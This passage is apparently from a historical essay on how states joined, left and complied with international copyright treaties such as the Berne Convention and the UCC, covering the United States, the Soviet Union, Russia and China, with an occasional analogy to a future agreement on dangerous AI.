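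One could object that this wartime record is weak evidence about ordinary rivalry. Governments at war block payments to the enemy and take over its factories and ships, and royalties are minor by comparison. By mid-1943 the Custodian had seized interests in 318 businesses and 36,675 patents, so he was not singling out copyright. Few people would expect an agreement between rivals to work normally once they are at war.

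The objection is a good reason not to use the seizures to predict how states behave in peacetime, but it does less to explain the choices governments made during the wars. Britain put enemy copyrights in trust in 1916, yet it recognised national treatment in 1939, at the start of a longer and more destructive war. The United States took tens of thousands of copyrights from the French, who were not its enemies, and kept German royalties long after West Germany had become an ally. A state can also set aside the rights of a country it is not at war with, as Russia has done since 2022.

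The wars also show which works a government is most tempted to take. Apart from music that brought in money, the Custodian concentrated on books about explosives, metals, radio and chemistry. Seizing novels would have done little for the war effort, so respecting their copyright was easy. An agreement on dangerous AI would cover technology with military uses, so what happened to the chemistry books is a better guide to the pressure it would face than what happened to the two Verdi operas in Hamburg.

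## The Universal Copyright Convention, the cost of leaving Berne, and US entry, 1945–1989

After the Second World War, American publishers still relied on bilateral arrangements and simultaneous publication in Berne countries to protect their books in Europe. In 1928, the Berne members' conference in Rome had asked governments to prepare a worldwide agreement based on both Berne and the copyright convention that the American republics had signed in Buenos Aires in 1910. Belgium postponed the follow-up conference planned for 1936, and then the war stopped the work. In 1947 the United States revived the idea at UNESCO, outside the Berne Union.

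Arpad Bogsch, who attended Berne's 1948 conference as a Hungarian delegate and later ran WIPO, called the UCC a great setback for the Berne Union and blamed Berne's own members. In WIPO's *The Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1986), he wrote that the United States had mainly wanted a shorter minimum term and a looser ban on formalities. The leading Berne countries opposed both, then granted both in the UCC in 1952. WIPO competed with UNESCO over copyright, so Bogsch had reason to regret the UCC. He passed over an advantage of having a second treaty, which let Berne's members keep their stricter rules among themselves while making a deal with the Americans.

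### What the UCC asked for

Until 1978 American copyright lasted 28 years from publication, and the owner could renew it for another 28. For a book published in 1900 by a novelist who died in 1940, American copyright would have ended in 1956 at the latest, while Berne's term of life plus 50 years would have run until 1990. The UCC's shorter minimum let the United States keep its system.

The UCC's drafters compromised on formalities. A country could still require registration, deposit of copies or a printed notice, but it had to treat all those formalities as complete if a book from another UCC country carried the © symbol, the owner's name and the year of first publication. Most books still carry this notice on the back of the title page. The Commonwealth's *International Copyright*, a guide for member governments, explains that the UCC did not make the symbol a condition of copyright, though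 people often think it did. Few countries other than the United States required formalities, so in practice a French publisher printed the symbol to get protection in America.

The United States became a party to the Universal Copyright Convention (UCC) on 16 September 1955, the day it took effect. By January 1982 the UCC had caught up with the older Berne Convention, with 73 members to Berne's 72. Many countries belonged to both.

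### The penalty for trading down

The UCC created a new danger for Berne because members could now leave for a treaty that required less of them. Suppose a country that imports most of its books belongs to both. Under Berne, it must protect a French novel for the author's life plus 50 years, with no formalities. If it left Berne and stayed in the UCC, it would owe French authors only the UCC's shorter term and could require the © notice. France, also a UCC member, would still have to protect that country's novels as it protects French ones. The importing country would therefore pay less to foreign authors, while its own authors kept their rights abroad.

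Berne's members anticipated this. From 1948 to 1952, their permanent committee's main concern was a "safeguard clause", which became a declaration attached to Article XVII of the UCC. The declaration, reproduced in IPPT's *Appendix Declaration relating to Article XVII*, has two paragraphs that bind states belonging to both treaties.

Under paragraph (a), if a work's country of origin has withdrawn from Berne after 1 January 1951, the UCC does not protect that work in Berne countries. A novel first published at home by an author from the departing country would therefore lose its UCC protection in France, Britain, Italy and every other Berne member. The paragraph does not free the departing country from its own UCC duties to French authors, which it could escape only by leaving the UCC too. The cut-off date is more than a year before the UCC's adoption, presumably so that no country could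 avoid the penalty by leaving Berne during the drafting.

Paragraph (b) deals with countries that stay in Berne. Between two members, Berne alone governs works that originate in a Berne country, so Belgium, for example, could not remain in Berne and offer French authors only what the UCC required.

A famous author from a country that had left Berne could still avoid the penalty by publishing first in Paris, which secured Berne protection. The penalty also didn't apply in the United States, which was outside Berne and went on protecting books from any UCC country.

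In the repeated-game model, a state that cheats secretly collects T, the high payoff from copying while the other side still complies. A state that leaves Berne lawfully never collects T, because its duties continue until its withdrawal takes effect, a year after it gives notice. It compares only R, its payoff as a member, with P, its payoff after leaving. For a country with few authors who sold abroad, the UCC risked raising P above R. The declaration lowered P again, at least for countries that cared about their authors' earnings in Europe.

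### Who left Berne

WIPO's centenary history and the treaty registers together show six withdrawals from Berne. The dates when countries rejoined come mainly from the Verdragenbank, and the UCC dates come from the U.S. Copyright Office's list of May 1999.

| State | Joined Berne | Withdrawal took effect | Joined the UCC | Returned to Berne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | 1893 | 1900 | – | 2006, after independence |
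| Liberia | 1908 | 1930 | 1956 | 8 March 1989 |
| Haiti | 1887 | 1943 | 1955 | 11 January 1996 |
| Indonesia | 1913, under Dutch rule | 19 February 1960 | Not listed | 5 September 1997 |
| Syria | 1924, under French rule | 12 January 1962 | Not listed | 11 June 2004 |
| Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) | 1963 | 20 September 1970 | Not listed | 24 January 1976 |

Estonia and Latvia also dropped out in 1940, when the Soviet Union absorbed them. Haiti withdrew in 1943, but none of the major powers left during the Second World War. Haiti's withdrawal does not appear in the Dutch register of the 1928 text because it never adopted that text.

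Indonesia's case is the clearest. The Netherlands had brought its colony into Berne, and in February 1956 the independent government confirmed that it would remain a member. It gave notice on 19 February 1959, and its membership ended exactly a year later, according to WIPO's register. A new state short of textbooks had an obvious reason to translate and reprint foreign ones without paying. Indonesia stayed out for 37 years. WIPO's register also shows that Syria, which France had brought into the convention, gave notice on 12 January 1961 and left a year later.

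Indonesia, Syria and Upper Volta did not join the UCC after leaving Berne. Their authors therefore had no treaty protection in Berne countries for the declaration to remove. Haiti and Liberia did join the UCC after leaving Berne, but they had left before 1951 and so escaped the penalty. After the cut-off date, no state swapped Berne for the UCC alone. This could be because the deterrent worked or because hardly any state wanted to make the swap.

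### The revolt at Stockholm

Berne's membership changed quickly around 1960, when former colonies such as Senegal, Mali, Niger and Ivory Coast confirmed the membership they had acquired under colonial rule. These countries were in the position of Scotchmer's importing country.

At the Stockholm conference in June and July 1967, these countries and their allies pressed for better terms. A committee chaired by Sher Singh of India drafted a Protocol Regarding Developing Countries, which allowed those countries exceptions to the general rules. The conference made the Protocol an integral part of the revised convention, so no country could accept the new rules on authors' rights without also accepting it.

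The richer members had signed the Stockholm text, but within months it was clear that many would not ratify it because they thought the exceptions went too far. Berne's permanent committee had noted the problem by December 1967. Members could adopt the text's administrative articles without the rest, and WIPO's register shows that many did, including Austria, Denmark, West Germany and Finland. Only six states accepted everything: Chad, East Germany, Mauritania, Pakistan, Romania and Senegal. The new rules needed five acceptances from existing members. Chad and Mauritania were not yet members when they accepted, so only four acceptances counted and the rules never took effect.

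Each group could therefore stop the other from getting what it wanted. The developing countries had the votes to write concessions into the treaty, and the publishing countries could make those concessions worthless by declining to ratify.

In July 1971 the members of both treaties met in Paris and revised the two texts together. In Berne, they kept Stockholm's general rules on authors' rights and replaced the Protocol with the appendix that lets developing countries issue compulsory licences. They added nearly identical provisions to the UCC, so a developing country could no longer get easier licences by choosing one treaty over the other. The UCC's members also exempted developing countries from the penalty in the Article XVII declaration, so a developing country could now leave Berne and keep UCC protection in Berne's member states. The preamble to UNESCO's *Universal Copyright Convention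 as revised at Paris on 24 July 1971* (1971) still described the UCC as a system "additional to, and without impairing" existing ones.

### Whether the penalty or the concessions kept members in

The exemption lets us roughly separate the two explanations. If the penalty had been keeping reluctant members in Berne, some should have left once they were exempt, but none did. Upper Volta, the last state to withdraw, left in September 1970, before the Paris conference. WIPO's *Contracting Parties/Signatories Berne Convention Burkina Faso* shows that it rejoined in January 1976 under the Paris text, about fifteen months after that text's rules on authors' rights took effect. The Verdragenbank records no renunciation of the 1971 text.

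This favours the concessions, but hardly any countries used them. The Commonwealth's guide found that few developing countries had passed the necessary laws and that there were hardly any examples of compulsory licences. It suggested that this was because countries could usually negotiate acceptable licences with foreign publishers. The possibility of a compulsory licence may have helped them do so, since a publisher who refused a reasonable offer risked having the government set the terms. The Dutch register does not list Burkina Faso among the countries claiming the special options, but other governments still claim them, including the Maldives, which did so when it joined in November 2025.

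Staying was also easy for poor countries, because Berne had no sanctions and they could remain members while doing little about local reprints. The lack of enforcement probably did as much as the appendix to keep such countries in. It also means we can infer little from a full membership list about how many foreign authors were being paid.

The penalty for leaving Berne may have mattered more before 1971. Until then it applied to every country, so a developing country that still wanted its authors protected in Europe had to seek better terms inside Berne, which is roughly what happened at Stockholm. The evidence is thin, because only three states left between 1952 and 1971, and none of them wanted the protection that the penalty threatened to remove.

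### The United States joins

Congress rewrote American copyright law in 1976 and, from 1978, based the term on the author's life, which removed one of the two main conflicts with Berne. The other was formalities. In 1978 WIPO gathered consultants to discuss a protocol that would have let the United States join Berne and keep, for a limited time, the formalities that the UCC allowed. The consultants liked the idea, but WIPO shelved it a couple of years later after the Americans said there was a real chance their law would change. By 1986 both Congress and the administration were studying the necessary amendments.

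Three pressures are usually given for the United States finally joining Berne. One is its departure from UNESCO at the end of 1984. The UCC's secretariat was at UNESCO, so the United States lost much of its say over the staff and budget behind the main treaty protecting its authors. But American law had been moving towards Berne for eight years by then, so leaving UNESCO can at most have sped up entry. Stephens explains American entry without mentioning UNESCO.

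Trade was probably the stronger reason to join. American officials were pressing other governments to stop piracy of films, music and software, and those governments could reply that the United States had not joined the leading copyright treaty. Berne also filled gaps in American protection. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's list, Turkey, Egypt and Ivory Coast belonged to Berne but not to the UCC, and had no bilateral agreement with the United States. An American novel had no treaty protection in those countries unless it had been published simultaneously in a Berne country.

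The third pressure was technology. Jonathan Bailey, a copyright writer whom Stephens quotes, argues that the United States had never had enough motive to overhaul its laws, and that technological change forced it to join Berne. He sees its grudging compliance as proof.

The United States deposited its accession on 16 November 1988 and joined the Berne Convention on 1 March 1989. Copyright no longer depended on a printed notice, but Congress changed as little as it could. It left moral rights much as they were and did not restore copyright in old foreign works that had lost it. It still required registration before a lawsuit, but only for American works. This gave American authors a small reason to publish first in another Berne country, as they had once done to get Berne protection, so that their books would count as foreign and be exempt.

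Congress also wrote into the statute that nobody could claim a right "by virtue of, or in reliance upon" the Berne Convention, so a French novelist in an American court can rely only on American law. If that law falls short of what Berne requires, she has to persuade her own government to complain.

American membership made Berne more valuable to join, but the rush of new members in the 1990s had other causes too. Stephens writes that American entry opened the floodgates for other countries, which fits the dates only loosely. The Dutch register shows five other states joining or rejoining in 1989 and 1990, including Liberia a week after the United States, and more than forty between 1992 and 1999. By then the breakup of the Soviet Union had created new states, and joining the WTO meant accepting most of Berne's rules.

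### Leaving UNESCO without leaving the UCC

The United States returned to UNESCO in 2003, left again at the end of 2018 and came back in 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration gave notice of another withdrawal. Africanews (2025) quoted a White House spokesperson who objected to the agency's support for "woke, divisive cultural and social causes". The United States remains a full member until the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). Brookings (2025) counts it as the third American withdrawal.

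None of these decisions ended American obligations under the UCC, because it is a separate treaty with its own parties, and a government has to renounce it to leave. In May 1999, more than fourteen years after the first departure, the Copyright Office still listed the United States as a party to both the 1952 and 1971 texts.

If American works lost UCC protection at the end of 2026, it would make almost no difference to their authors' rights abroad. Cambodia was the last UCC member outside Berne, and it joined Berne in March 2022. Under paragraph (b) of the Article XVII declaration, the UCC does not apply between Berne members to works from Berne countries, so it has practically no books left to protect.

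## The Soviet Union and Russia: from free copying to membership, 1917–1995

The United States and the Soviet Union had no copyright relations until 27 May 1973, when the Soviet Union joined the Universal Copyright Convention (UCC). For the previous half century, Soviet publishers had translated and reprinted foreign books without owing their authors anything.

### Free translation after the revolution

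The new Soviet government had few copyright treaties to break. France, Germany, Belgium and Denmark had signed agreements with tsarist Russia between 1911 and 1915, each for only a few years. The dates in *International Copyright and the Soviet Union* (Cramer 1965) suggest that most simply ran out, although Goldman writes that the Soviet government withdrew from all of them. The French treaty expired in November 1915, while the tsar was still in power. The Belgian and Danish ones expired in 1918, and the Treaty of Versailles annulled the German one. In the 1920s Soviet negotiators sought new treaties with Britain, Germany and Italy, but got only a clause in a trade treaty with Italy, which had lapsed by 1937.

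Under Soviet law, an author who first published abroad had copyright only through a treaty. Anyone could translate a published work without the author's consent. Officials defended free translation as a way to bring books to the country's many small language groups. Cramer thought this was a pretext, because the state owned the publishers and could order any translation it liked. He pointed out that Soviet authors usually got a reduced royalty when their books were translated, while foreigners got nothing.

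Cramer reports an estimate that Soviet publishers printed a billion copies of books under foreign copyright between 1917 and 1950, including more than 77 million by about 200 American authors. Jack London was the most popular foreign author, with over 20 million copies by 1959. *Legal Forms of the Use of Works of Literature, Science, and Technology* (Boguslavskii 1975), by a Soviet jurist, reports that Soviet publishers issued 157 million copies of American fiction from 1918 to 1972, in 3,633 printings and 55 languages. If the earlier 77 million were mostly fiction, output of American fiction rose from about 2.3 million copies a year before 1950 to about 3.6 million afterwards.

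The totals overstate what American authors lost. They include Mark Twain's books, and by the 1950s most of his novels were out of copyright in the United States too. Readers who bought a very cheap state edition also might not have bought one whose price included a royalty.

For 1972 alone, Boguslavskii gives 4.8 million copies of American fiction in 76 printings, while Time's *Rights and Copyrights* gives 8.1 million copies of American books of every kind. Neither source explains the gap, but the other 3.3 million were probably textbooks, science and other non-fiction. Soviet demand for American science was high, and by 1962 the country was reproducing more than 150 American scientific and technical journals for its own subscribers.

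Americans copied Soviet work too. A Washington firm, Scripta Technica, translated 63 Russian books and 22 journals without paying royalties. In 1952 the record label Colosseum refused to pay the American agent for Soviet music, arguing that the money would go to a hostile state. But Americans copied far fewer Soviet works than Soviet publishers copied American ones, as Wald notes in the 1978 essay *Soviet and American Copyright Laws*.

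### Foreign authors ask for payment

Roosevelt and Churchill raised the copying with Stalin in 1945 but achieved nothing. In 1958 the Authors League of America hired Adlai Stevenson, twice a presidential candidate, to negotiate in Moscow. He conceded that American authors had no claim under copyright law and based his case on other principles in Soviet statutes, such as the rule against unjust enrichment. He first asked for royalties dating back to 1917, then only for those since 1953, and got neither.

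The estate of Arthur Conan Doyle tried the same argument in a Soviet court. Its lawyer, Harold Berman of Harvard, claimed about two million roubles, 15 percent of what the Ministry of Culture and the publishers had allegedly earned from Doyle's books. The Supreme Court of the Russian republic rejected the claim in 1959 as an attempt to get round the copyright law.

Soviet publishers did pay some foreign writers, probably to stop them from campaigning. John Steinbeck got about $20,000 in roubles during a visit in 1947, Lillian Hellman received a cheque for $10,000 in 1956, and the humorist Art Buchwald got $70. Authors could not take roubles out of the country. Upton Sinclair heard that he could have another $50,000 if he went to Moscow and asked for it, but he was 85 and declined.

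Berne's members could in theory retaliate under the 1914 protocol. In 1960 an international league of authors' societies advised its members to press for retaliation if the Soviet Union and other outsiders would not offer fairer treatment. The threat was weak because Soviet authorities seldom secured Berne protection by publishing first in a Berne country, so they had little protection to lose. The best-known Soviet novel with Berne protection was *Doctor Zhivago*, which an Italian publisher had brought out against the authorities' wishes.

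### Why the Soviet Union joined in 1973

Cramer thought in 1965 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to join the Universal Copyright Convention (UCC) soon. Soviet readers wanted foreign books much more than foreigners wanted Soviet ones, so royalties would drain foreign currency. Officials also said that royalties would raise book prices, though Cramer thought the effect would be small. They wanted to keep editing foreign works for political purposes, and they feared that recognising copyright would encourage claims over copied patents. Soviet authors also had a reason to resist, because joining could reduce the profits of state publishers, which paid part of those profits into a benefit fund for writers.

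Some of these obstacles had weakened by 1973. The Soviet Union joined the main patent treaty in 1965, and it signed copyright treaties with Hungary and then Bulgaria. In May 1972 President Nixon visited Moscow, and the two governments signed an agreement on science and technology. Boguslavskii presents the accession as part of a policy of peaceful coexistence. A Soviet jurist writing for American lawyers would be expected to say this, but the timing supports him. The Soviet government was also seeking trade with the West, which gave it a reason to end a long-standing complaint.

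The Soviet Union also wanted to earn money from its books. Without copyright relations, an American publisher who paid to translate a Soviet novel could not stop a competitor from selling another translation. Two English versions of *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*, Alexander Solzhenitsyn's novel about a labour camp, came out on the same day in 1963, and the publisher of the "authorized" one had no legal basis to sue. Goldman says foreign publishers therefore avoided Soviet books, which gave the Soviet government a strong economic reason to join. Kondrashina (2020), a study of the trade in Soviet classical recordings, likewise finds that Soviet motives had become highly commercial by the 1970s.

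The Soviet Union was still mainly an importer, however, and it chose terms that suited one. The revised UCC of 1971 required exclusive rights over reproduction, public performance and broadcasting, whereas Soviet law often let newspapers, radio, television and film-makers reproduce published works without consent or payment. Once the 1971 text took effect, in July 1974, no state could join the 1952 text alone. The Soviet government deposited its accession to the 1952 text on 27 February 1973, more than a year earlier. The 1952 text therefore continued to govern relations between the Soviet Union and the United States, even though the United States had accepted the 1971 text. Wald suggests that the Soviet government chose the date to avoid the 1971 requirements. This is an inference, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

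Joining the UCC required two changes to Soviet law. Translators now needed the author's consent, and the term of copyright rose from 15 years after the author's death to 25, the UCC's basic minimum. The only Soviet declaration about the treaty in WIPO's records objected to a clause on extending it to colonies.

The most valuable term exempted existing books from protection. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Soviet Union Joins Universal Copyright Convention* (1973) explained that neither country had to protect works first published in the other before 27 May 1973. Soviet publishers could keep printing everything Hemingway and Steinbeck had published in their lifetimes without paying their heirs. Americans could do the same with older Soviet books, but they wanted fewer of them. In the repeated-game model, the Soviet Union gave up T, the gain from copying while others complied, only on new works.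 It could still copy decades of older books, so it lost little at first by joining.

### The fear that Moscow would use copyright against dissidents

Many Western writers and publishers thought the accession was a trap, because Soviet law allowed the state to buy an author's copyright without his consent. In *Moscow's Copyright Maneuver* (May 1973), Gamson imagined a banned novelist who smuggles a manuscript to an American publisher. The Soviet government forces a sale of his copyright, then sues the publisher for infringement. Even if such a suit failed in an American court, publishers might drop dissidents to avoid trouble or to keep their access to approved Soviet authors.

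Six Moscow intellectuals, including the physicist Andrei Sakharov, wrote to UNESCO that Soviet officials might use the Universal Copyright Convention (UCC) to make Soviet censorship legal internationally. The American embassy told the Soviet government that the UCC did not require American courts to stop the publication of books written in violation of Soviet law. Senator John McClellan introduced a bill to let foreign authors keep their American copyright whatever their own governments decreed. Maggs (1974), in *New Directions in US-USSR Copyright Relations*, complained that the Western press had often misreported the law during the controversy.

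Congress adopted McClellan's idea in section 201(e) of the Copyright Act of 1976, which took effect in 1978. Under that section, a government's attempt to seize an individual author's copyright, or to exercise the owner's rights, has no effect in American copyright law unless the author has already transferred the copyright voluntarily.

Wald found several weaknesses in the section. It binds only American courts, and he found no other country with a similar rule, so the Soviet government could still sue in London or Paris. An author living in the Soviet Union would also struggle to prove that a sale to the state was forced, because saying so could put him in danger. Wald also argued that the section would not help an author who had willingly given an American publisher the right to print his book, because that transfer was voluntary. That reading seems strained, since an author who had already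 sold his American rights would have had none left for the state to seize.

The Soviet authorities never used the tactic. Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago* appeared in Paris in December 1973, seven months after the Soviet accession, and would have been the obvious book to sue over. The authorities arrested and expelled him in February 1974 but did not bring a copyright case. Wald wrote in 1978 that the state had seldom used compulsory purchase, and had done so mainly to buy out authors' heirs cheaply.

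Section 201(e) cannot explain this restraint in the first years, because Congress had not yet passed it, but the embassy's warning may have helped. The Soviet government had easier ways to punish a writer, including criminal charges for anti-Soviet agitation. A lawsuit in New York would have publicized the book and damaged Soviet prestige, and the government might well have lost. Western publishers were also using copyright to help dissidents. In 1972 the English publisher of Solzhenitsyn's *August 1914* won a case against a seller who claimed that the novel's underground circulation in Russia had put it in the public domain.

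### Payment through a state monopoly

The Soviet Union set up the All-Union Copyright Agency, known by its Russian initials VAAP, in September 1973. The Russian Authors' Society (RAO) says in its own history that the country created the agency because it needed to join the UCC. VAAP handled contracts for Soviet works sold abroad and for foreign works that Soviet publishers wanted.

An American novelist therefore had one possible buyer in the Soviet Union. Wald describes the negotiation as take-it-or-leave-it, since the novelist could bargain only by refusing publication there. VAAP, by contrast, could invite several American publishers to bid for a popular Soviet novel. National treatment did not help the American novelist much, because Soviet authors also had to accept official rates. Those rates depended on things like genre, length and edition size. E.P. Gavrilov, a Moscow law professor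 writing in a WIPO journal (1990), said that they still did not depend on a book's price or sales. Only three of the fifteen Soviet republics set a fee for translating foreign fiction, and elsewhere the parties had to agree on one.

Even so, the position of foreign authors improved. Boguslavskii writes that they could take their royalties in their own country's currency or in roubles, whereas earlier payments had mostly been in roubles that they had to spend in the Soviet Union. He also says that Soviet film-makers now had to pay to adapt an American novel that had not yet appeared in Soviet translation.

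The earliest sign of a change in behaviour is a newspaper report of September 1973, cited by Maggs, that the Soviet Union had stopped selling pirated copies of foreign journals. This is a single press report, but copied journals had been a large part of the trade, and ending their sale would have been a loss to Soviet scientists.

Americans complained mainly about the exceptions in Soviet law. In May 1973 the magazine *World* said that the Soviet Union had excluded all scientific and educational works from the convention. Boguslavskii replied that the exception covered only photocopying in small numbers, without sale, as in Britain and Sweden. Gamson worried more about the rules that let newspapers, filmmakers and broadcasters reproduce whole works without payment, because many American authors earned a substantial part of their income from these uses.

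Such a complaint was hard to turn into a charge that the Soviet Union had breached the treaty. The 1952 text required "adequate and effective protection" without defining it, and the Soviet exceptions applied to Soviet authors as well. Authors could not challenge another state's law under the treaty. Their governments could go to the International Court of Justice, but none had ever done so over the UCC. The Soviet Union could therefore comply with the treaty while giving foreign authors much less than they would have received in France.

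### After détente

Détente collapsed when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The United States restricted grain sales and led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. Neither government left the UCC, although either could have done so with a year's notice. The Soviet Union even took on new copyright obligations to Western countries through treaties with Austria in 1981 and Sweden in 1986. The Swedish treaty covered works published before 1973, which the UCC did not.

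The treaty was probably easy to keep. Copying new American novels would have saved the Soviet state little money, because it could still print older ones for free and VAAP's monopoly let it limit what it paid for new ones. Breaking the treaty would also have put at risk the money that Soviet books and recordings earned in the West. The United States could have punished the Soviet Union by ending protection for Soviet authors, but that would have been a weak penalty compared with a grain embargo.

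The Soviet Union therefore remained a member through the crisis. It is much less clear how carefully VAAP honoured its contracts in the early 1980s, or how often state broadcasters used American works without paying. By 1991 American film companies were complaining of rampant piracy. This copying was harder to control than printing, because when the state owned every publishing house, the government could comply by giving orders to its own employees, but stopping private video pirates took police and courts that were willing to act.

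### Lower tariffs for joining Berne

On 19 April 1989, seven weeks after the United States entered Berne, a Soviet deputy foreign minister announced that his country would soon follow. In March 1990 President Gorbachev called for the necessary legislation. Goldman's comparison shows that Soviet law fell short of Berne's requirements. The state would have to extend copyright after an author's death from 25 to 50 years and give up the rules that let broadcasters and film-makers use published works without consent.

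Gavrilov described the gains Soviet lawyers saw in joining Berne. Membership would increase confidence abroad, so that foreigners would use more Soviet works, and it would strengthen protection for authors at home. He gave less weight to winning protection in the two dozen countries that belonged to Berne but not to the UCC. The burdens he listed were an annual contribution, higher royalties to both foreign and Soviet authors, and the work of monitoring what radio and television used. Goldman noted that Berne would also protect older Soviet works abroad, which the UCC had not done.

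The United States then tied lower tariffs to the promise. Gorbachev and President Bush signed a trade agreement on 1 June 1990 that required the Soviet Union to join Berne, protect sound recordings and take substantive steps towards a new law by 1991. In return, the United States would give Soviet goods most-favoured-nation status, meaning the ordinary low tariffs it gave most countries. According to *The Empire Strikes Back* (Fleishman, 1993), this would cut the average tariff on them from 34 percent to 6.7 percent.

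The immediate benefit was modest. The status would cut the price of a bottle of vodka by up to $1.25, but American trade specialists doubted that Soviet manufactured goods would find many buyers in the United States. Soviet officials hoped the status would reassure investors.

The Motion Picture Association of America, which represents the big studios, stopped exporting films to the Soviet Union and lobbied in Washington against the trade agreement. In July 1991 the US Trade Representative, Carla Hills, said that inadequate protection of intellectual property was the only issue still holding it up. Fleishman gives the studios most of the credit for getting Soviet legislators to propose stricter laws. But the Soviet government had announced its plan to join Berne more than a year before it signed the trade agreement, so American pressure probably did more to set the terms and timetable than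 to create the policy.

Congress approved the trade agreement in late 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Russia took over both the agreement and the Soviet UCC membership. It ratified the agreement in June 1992 and promised a new copyright law by the end of that year, but missed the deadline. The studios lifted their embargo on the other former Soviet republics in December 1992 but kept it on Russia until parliament passed the law in July 1993. Russia deposited its accession to the Berne Convention in December 1994 and became a member on 13 March 1995.

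### Russia's reservation on older works

Article 18 of Berne created the same difficulty for Russia as it had for the United States in 1989. The article exempts works whose copyright has expired, but American books published before May 1973 had never been under copyright in Russia, so on an ordinary reading Russia had to start protecting them.

The Russian government worried about its trade balance if publishers suddenly owed royalties on foreign books from before 1973. It therefore joined the Berne Convention with a declaration that the convention would not extend to works "already in the public domain in its territory". This covered works that had never had copyright there as well as works that had lost it, so the older foreign books stayed free to copy. Article 18 lets each country decide the conditions for applying its rule, which gave Russia's lawyers an argument for the declaration,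 but Western governments, especially the United States, rejected their interpretation.

The bargain was uneven. In 1994 Congress restored copyrights in foreign works, including Russian ones, so from January 1996 American orchestras had to pay to perform works such as Prokofiev's *Peter and the Wolf*, while Russian publishers still paid nothing for Hemingway's novels.

Russia kept this advantage for nine years. In 2004, while negotiating to join the WTO, it amended its copyright law to protect older foreign works that were still in copyright at home. It joined the WTO in August 2012 and then formally withdrew the declaration.

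## China joins under trade pressure, 1979–2001

In July 1979 the People's Republic of China, which then had no copyright law, first promised the United States that it would protect copyright. The promise was part of a trade agreement under which each country would charge its ordinary low tariffs on the other's goods. American law allowed this for China only if the agreement also dealt with intellectual property. So in Article VI each government agreed to "take appropriate measures, under its laws and regulations" to give the other's citizens copyright protection equivalent to what its own citizens received in return.

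The two sides never agreed on what Article VI required. *From Pirates to Partners* (Yu, 2000) quotes the legal historian William Alford, who thought the Carter administration accepted loose wording because it wanted American business to support normal relations with China. For years Chinese commentators denied that the article required China to protect anything in particular.

China passed a trademark law in 1982 and a patent law in 1984, but no copyright law until 1990. Even then, an American novelist who published first in New York had no clear rights in Beijing, much as in Moscow before 1973. Some Chinese commentators now argued that Article VI was a copyright treaty after all, which would have protected her work. American officials wanted firmer protection, and by then Congress had given them a new way to get it.

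### How Special 301 works

Congress added Special 301 to American trade law in 1988. Each year the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, reviews how well other countries protect American patents, trademarks and copyrights. Film, music and software associations supply much of the evidence. Countries that cause some concern go on a watch list, and those with serious failings on a priority watch list. Neither listing starts a formal case.

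The USTR names a country a "priority foreign country" if its practices are among the worst and it is not negotiating in good faith or making significant progress. The USTR must then open an investigation and ask for talks within 30 days. The talks can last six months, or nine if the issues are complex or the country is already improving. If they fail, the USTR may put extra duties on the country's exports or withdraw other trade benefits. If they succeed, the two governments sign an agreement and the USTR ends the case.

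The United States is both complainant and judge in this procedure. Congress later made clear that the USTR could find a country's protection inadequate even if the country complied with TRIPS, according to USTR (1997).

The United States would have achieved little by retaliating against Chinese copyrights, since Americans bought few Chinese books or films. But Americans bought about a third of China's exports, so tariffs on shoes and textiles could hurt China. In the repeated-game model, the tariffs lowered P, China's payoff after cooperation breaks down.

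### Three threats of a trade war

The USTR put China on the priority watch list in 1989 and named it a priority foreign country three times in the next seven years. The amounts and dates below come mainly from Yu and the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Trade Agreements* (2000).

| China named | American threat | Deadline | Chinese counter-threat | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 1991 | Tariffs on $1.5 billion of textiles, shoes, electronics and drugs | January 1992 | Tariffs on about $1.2 billion of aircraft, cotton, corn, steel and chemicals | 17 January 1992 |
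| 30 June 1994 | 100 percent duties on $1.08 billion of goods, including picture frames and cellular phones | 26 February 1995 | 100 percent duties on discs, cigarettes, alcohol and other goods; no more talks with American carmakers on joint ventures | 26 February 1995 |
| 30 April 1996 | Tariffs on about $2 billion of textiles, electronics, sporting goods and bicycles | 17 June 1996 | Tariffs on a similar amount of farm goods, cars, telecommunications equipment and discs | 17 June 1996 |

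The American tariff lists shrank as the deadlines approached. Window's *US threatens trade war* (1995) reported that the USTR had proposed tariffs on $2.8 billion of goods in January 1995, and The Christian Science Monitor's *US and China Brandish Swords Over Piracy of CDs and Videos* put the first list of 1996 at $3 billion. In 1995 the USTR heard 53 witnesses on which goods to tax and left out toys. Carlin's *Peking set to defy US ultimatum over trade* (1995) reported that, according to an official, the administration would otherwise be blamed for taking toys from children. China published its own list within an hour.

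The two sides threatened tariffs on roughly equal amounts of trade, but in 1995 the United States imported $45.6 billion of Chinese goods and exported only $11.7 billion to China. Tariffs on $2 billion of goods in each direction would have hit about 4 percent of Chinese sales to the United States and about 17 percent of American sales to China. China also aimed its threats at large companies with influence in Washington, such as aircraft and car makers. Neither government carried out its threat in any of the three rounds, so nobody knows which would have given way first.

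### Joining Berne on schedule

The first round brought China into the copyright treaties. By December 1991, China had agreed to join the Berne Convention but complained that South Korea had refused to join without facing similar criticism, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Deadline Looms in US-China Talks*. The United States had joined less than three years earlier, after staying out for a century.

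The agreement that ended the round, *People's Republic Of China Intellectual Property Rights Memorandum Of Understanding* (1992), set a date for each step. China's membership of Berne had to take effect by 15 October 1992, and did so that day. Until then, the memorandum itself served as a copyright treaty, with protection due to begin 60 days after signature, on 17 March, the date in the U.S. Copyright Office's list. China also joined the UCC on 30 October, although the memorandum did not require this. It joined a treaty against copying sound recordings in April 1993, a month before the deadline.

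China also accepted the obligation on older works that Russia refused in 1995, agreeing to protect every work from a Berne country that was still in copyright in its country of origin. In return, Americans could not claim for commercial copying done before the two countries had copyright relations, and anyone who already owned a copy could generally keep using it. China would protect computer programs as literary works for 50 years, without requiring registration or other formalities.

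The treaties would override Chinese law where they conflicted, and new regulations for foreign works would override the rules for domestic ones. A foreign author could therefore have stronger rights in China than a Chinese author, which Berne permits. As a result, Chinese writers gained less from the new rules than the Americans who had demanded them.

In 1994 the USTR found that China had kept most of its promises to pass laws but was not enforcing them.

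### The disc factories

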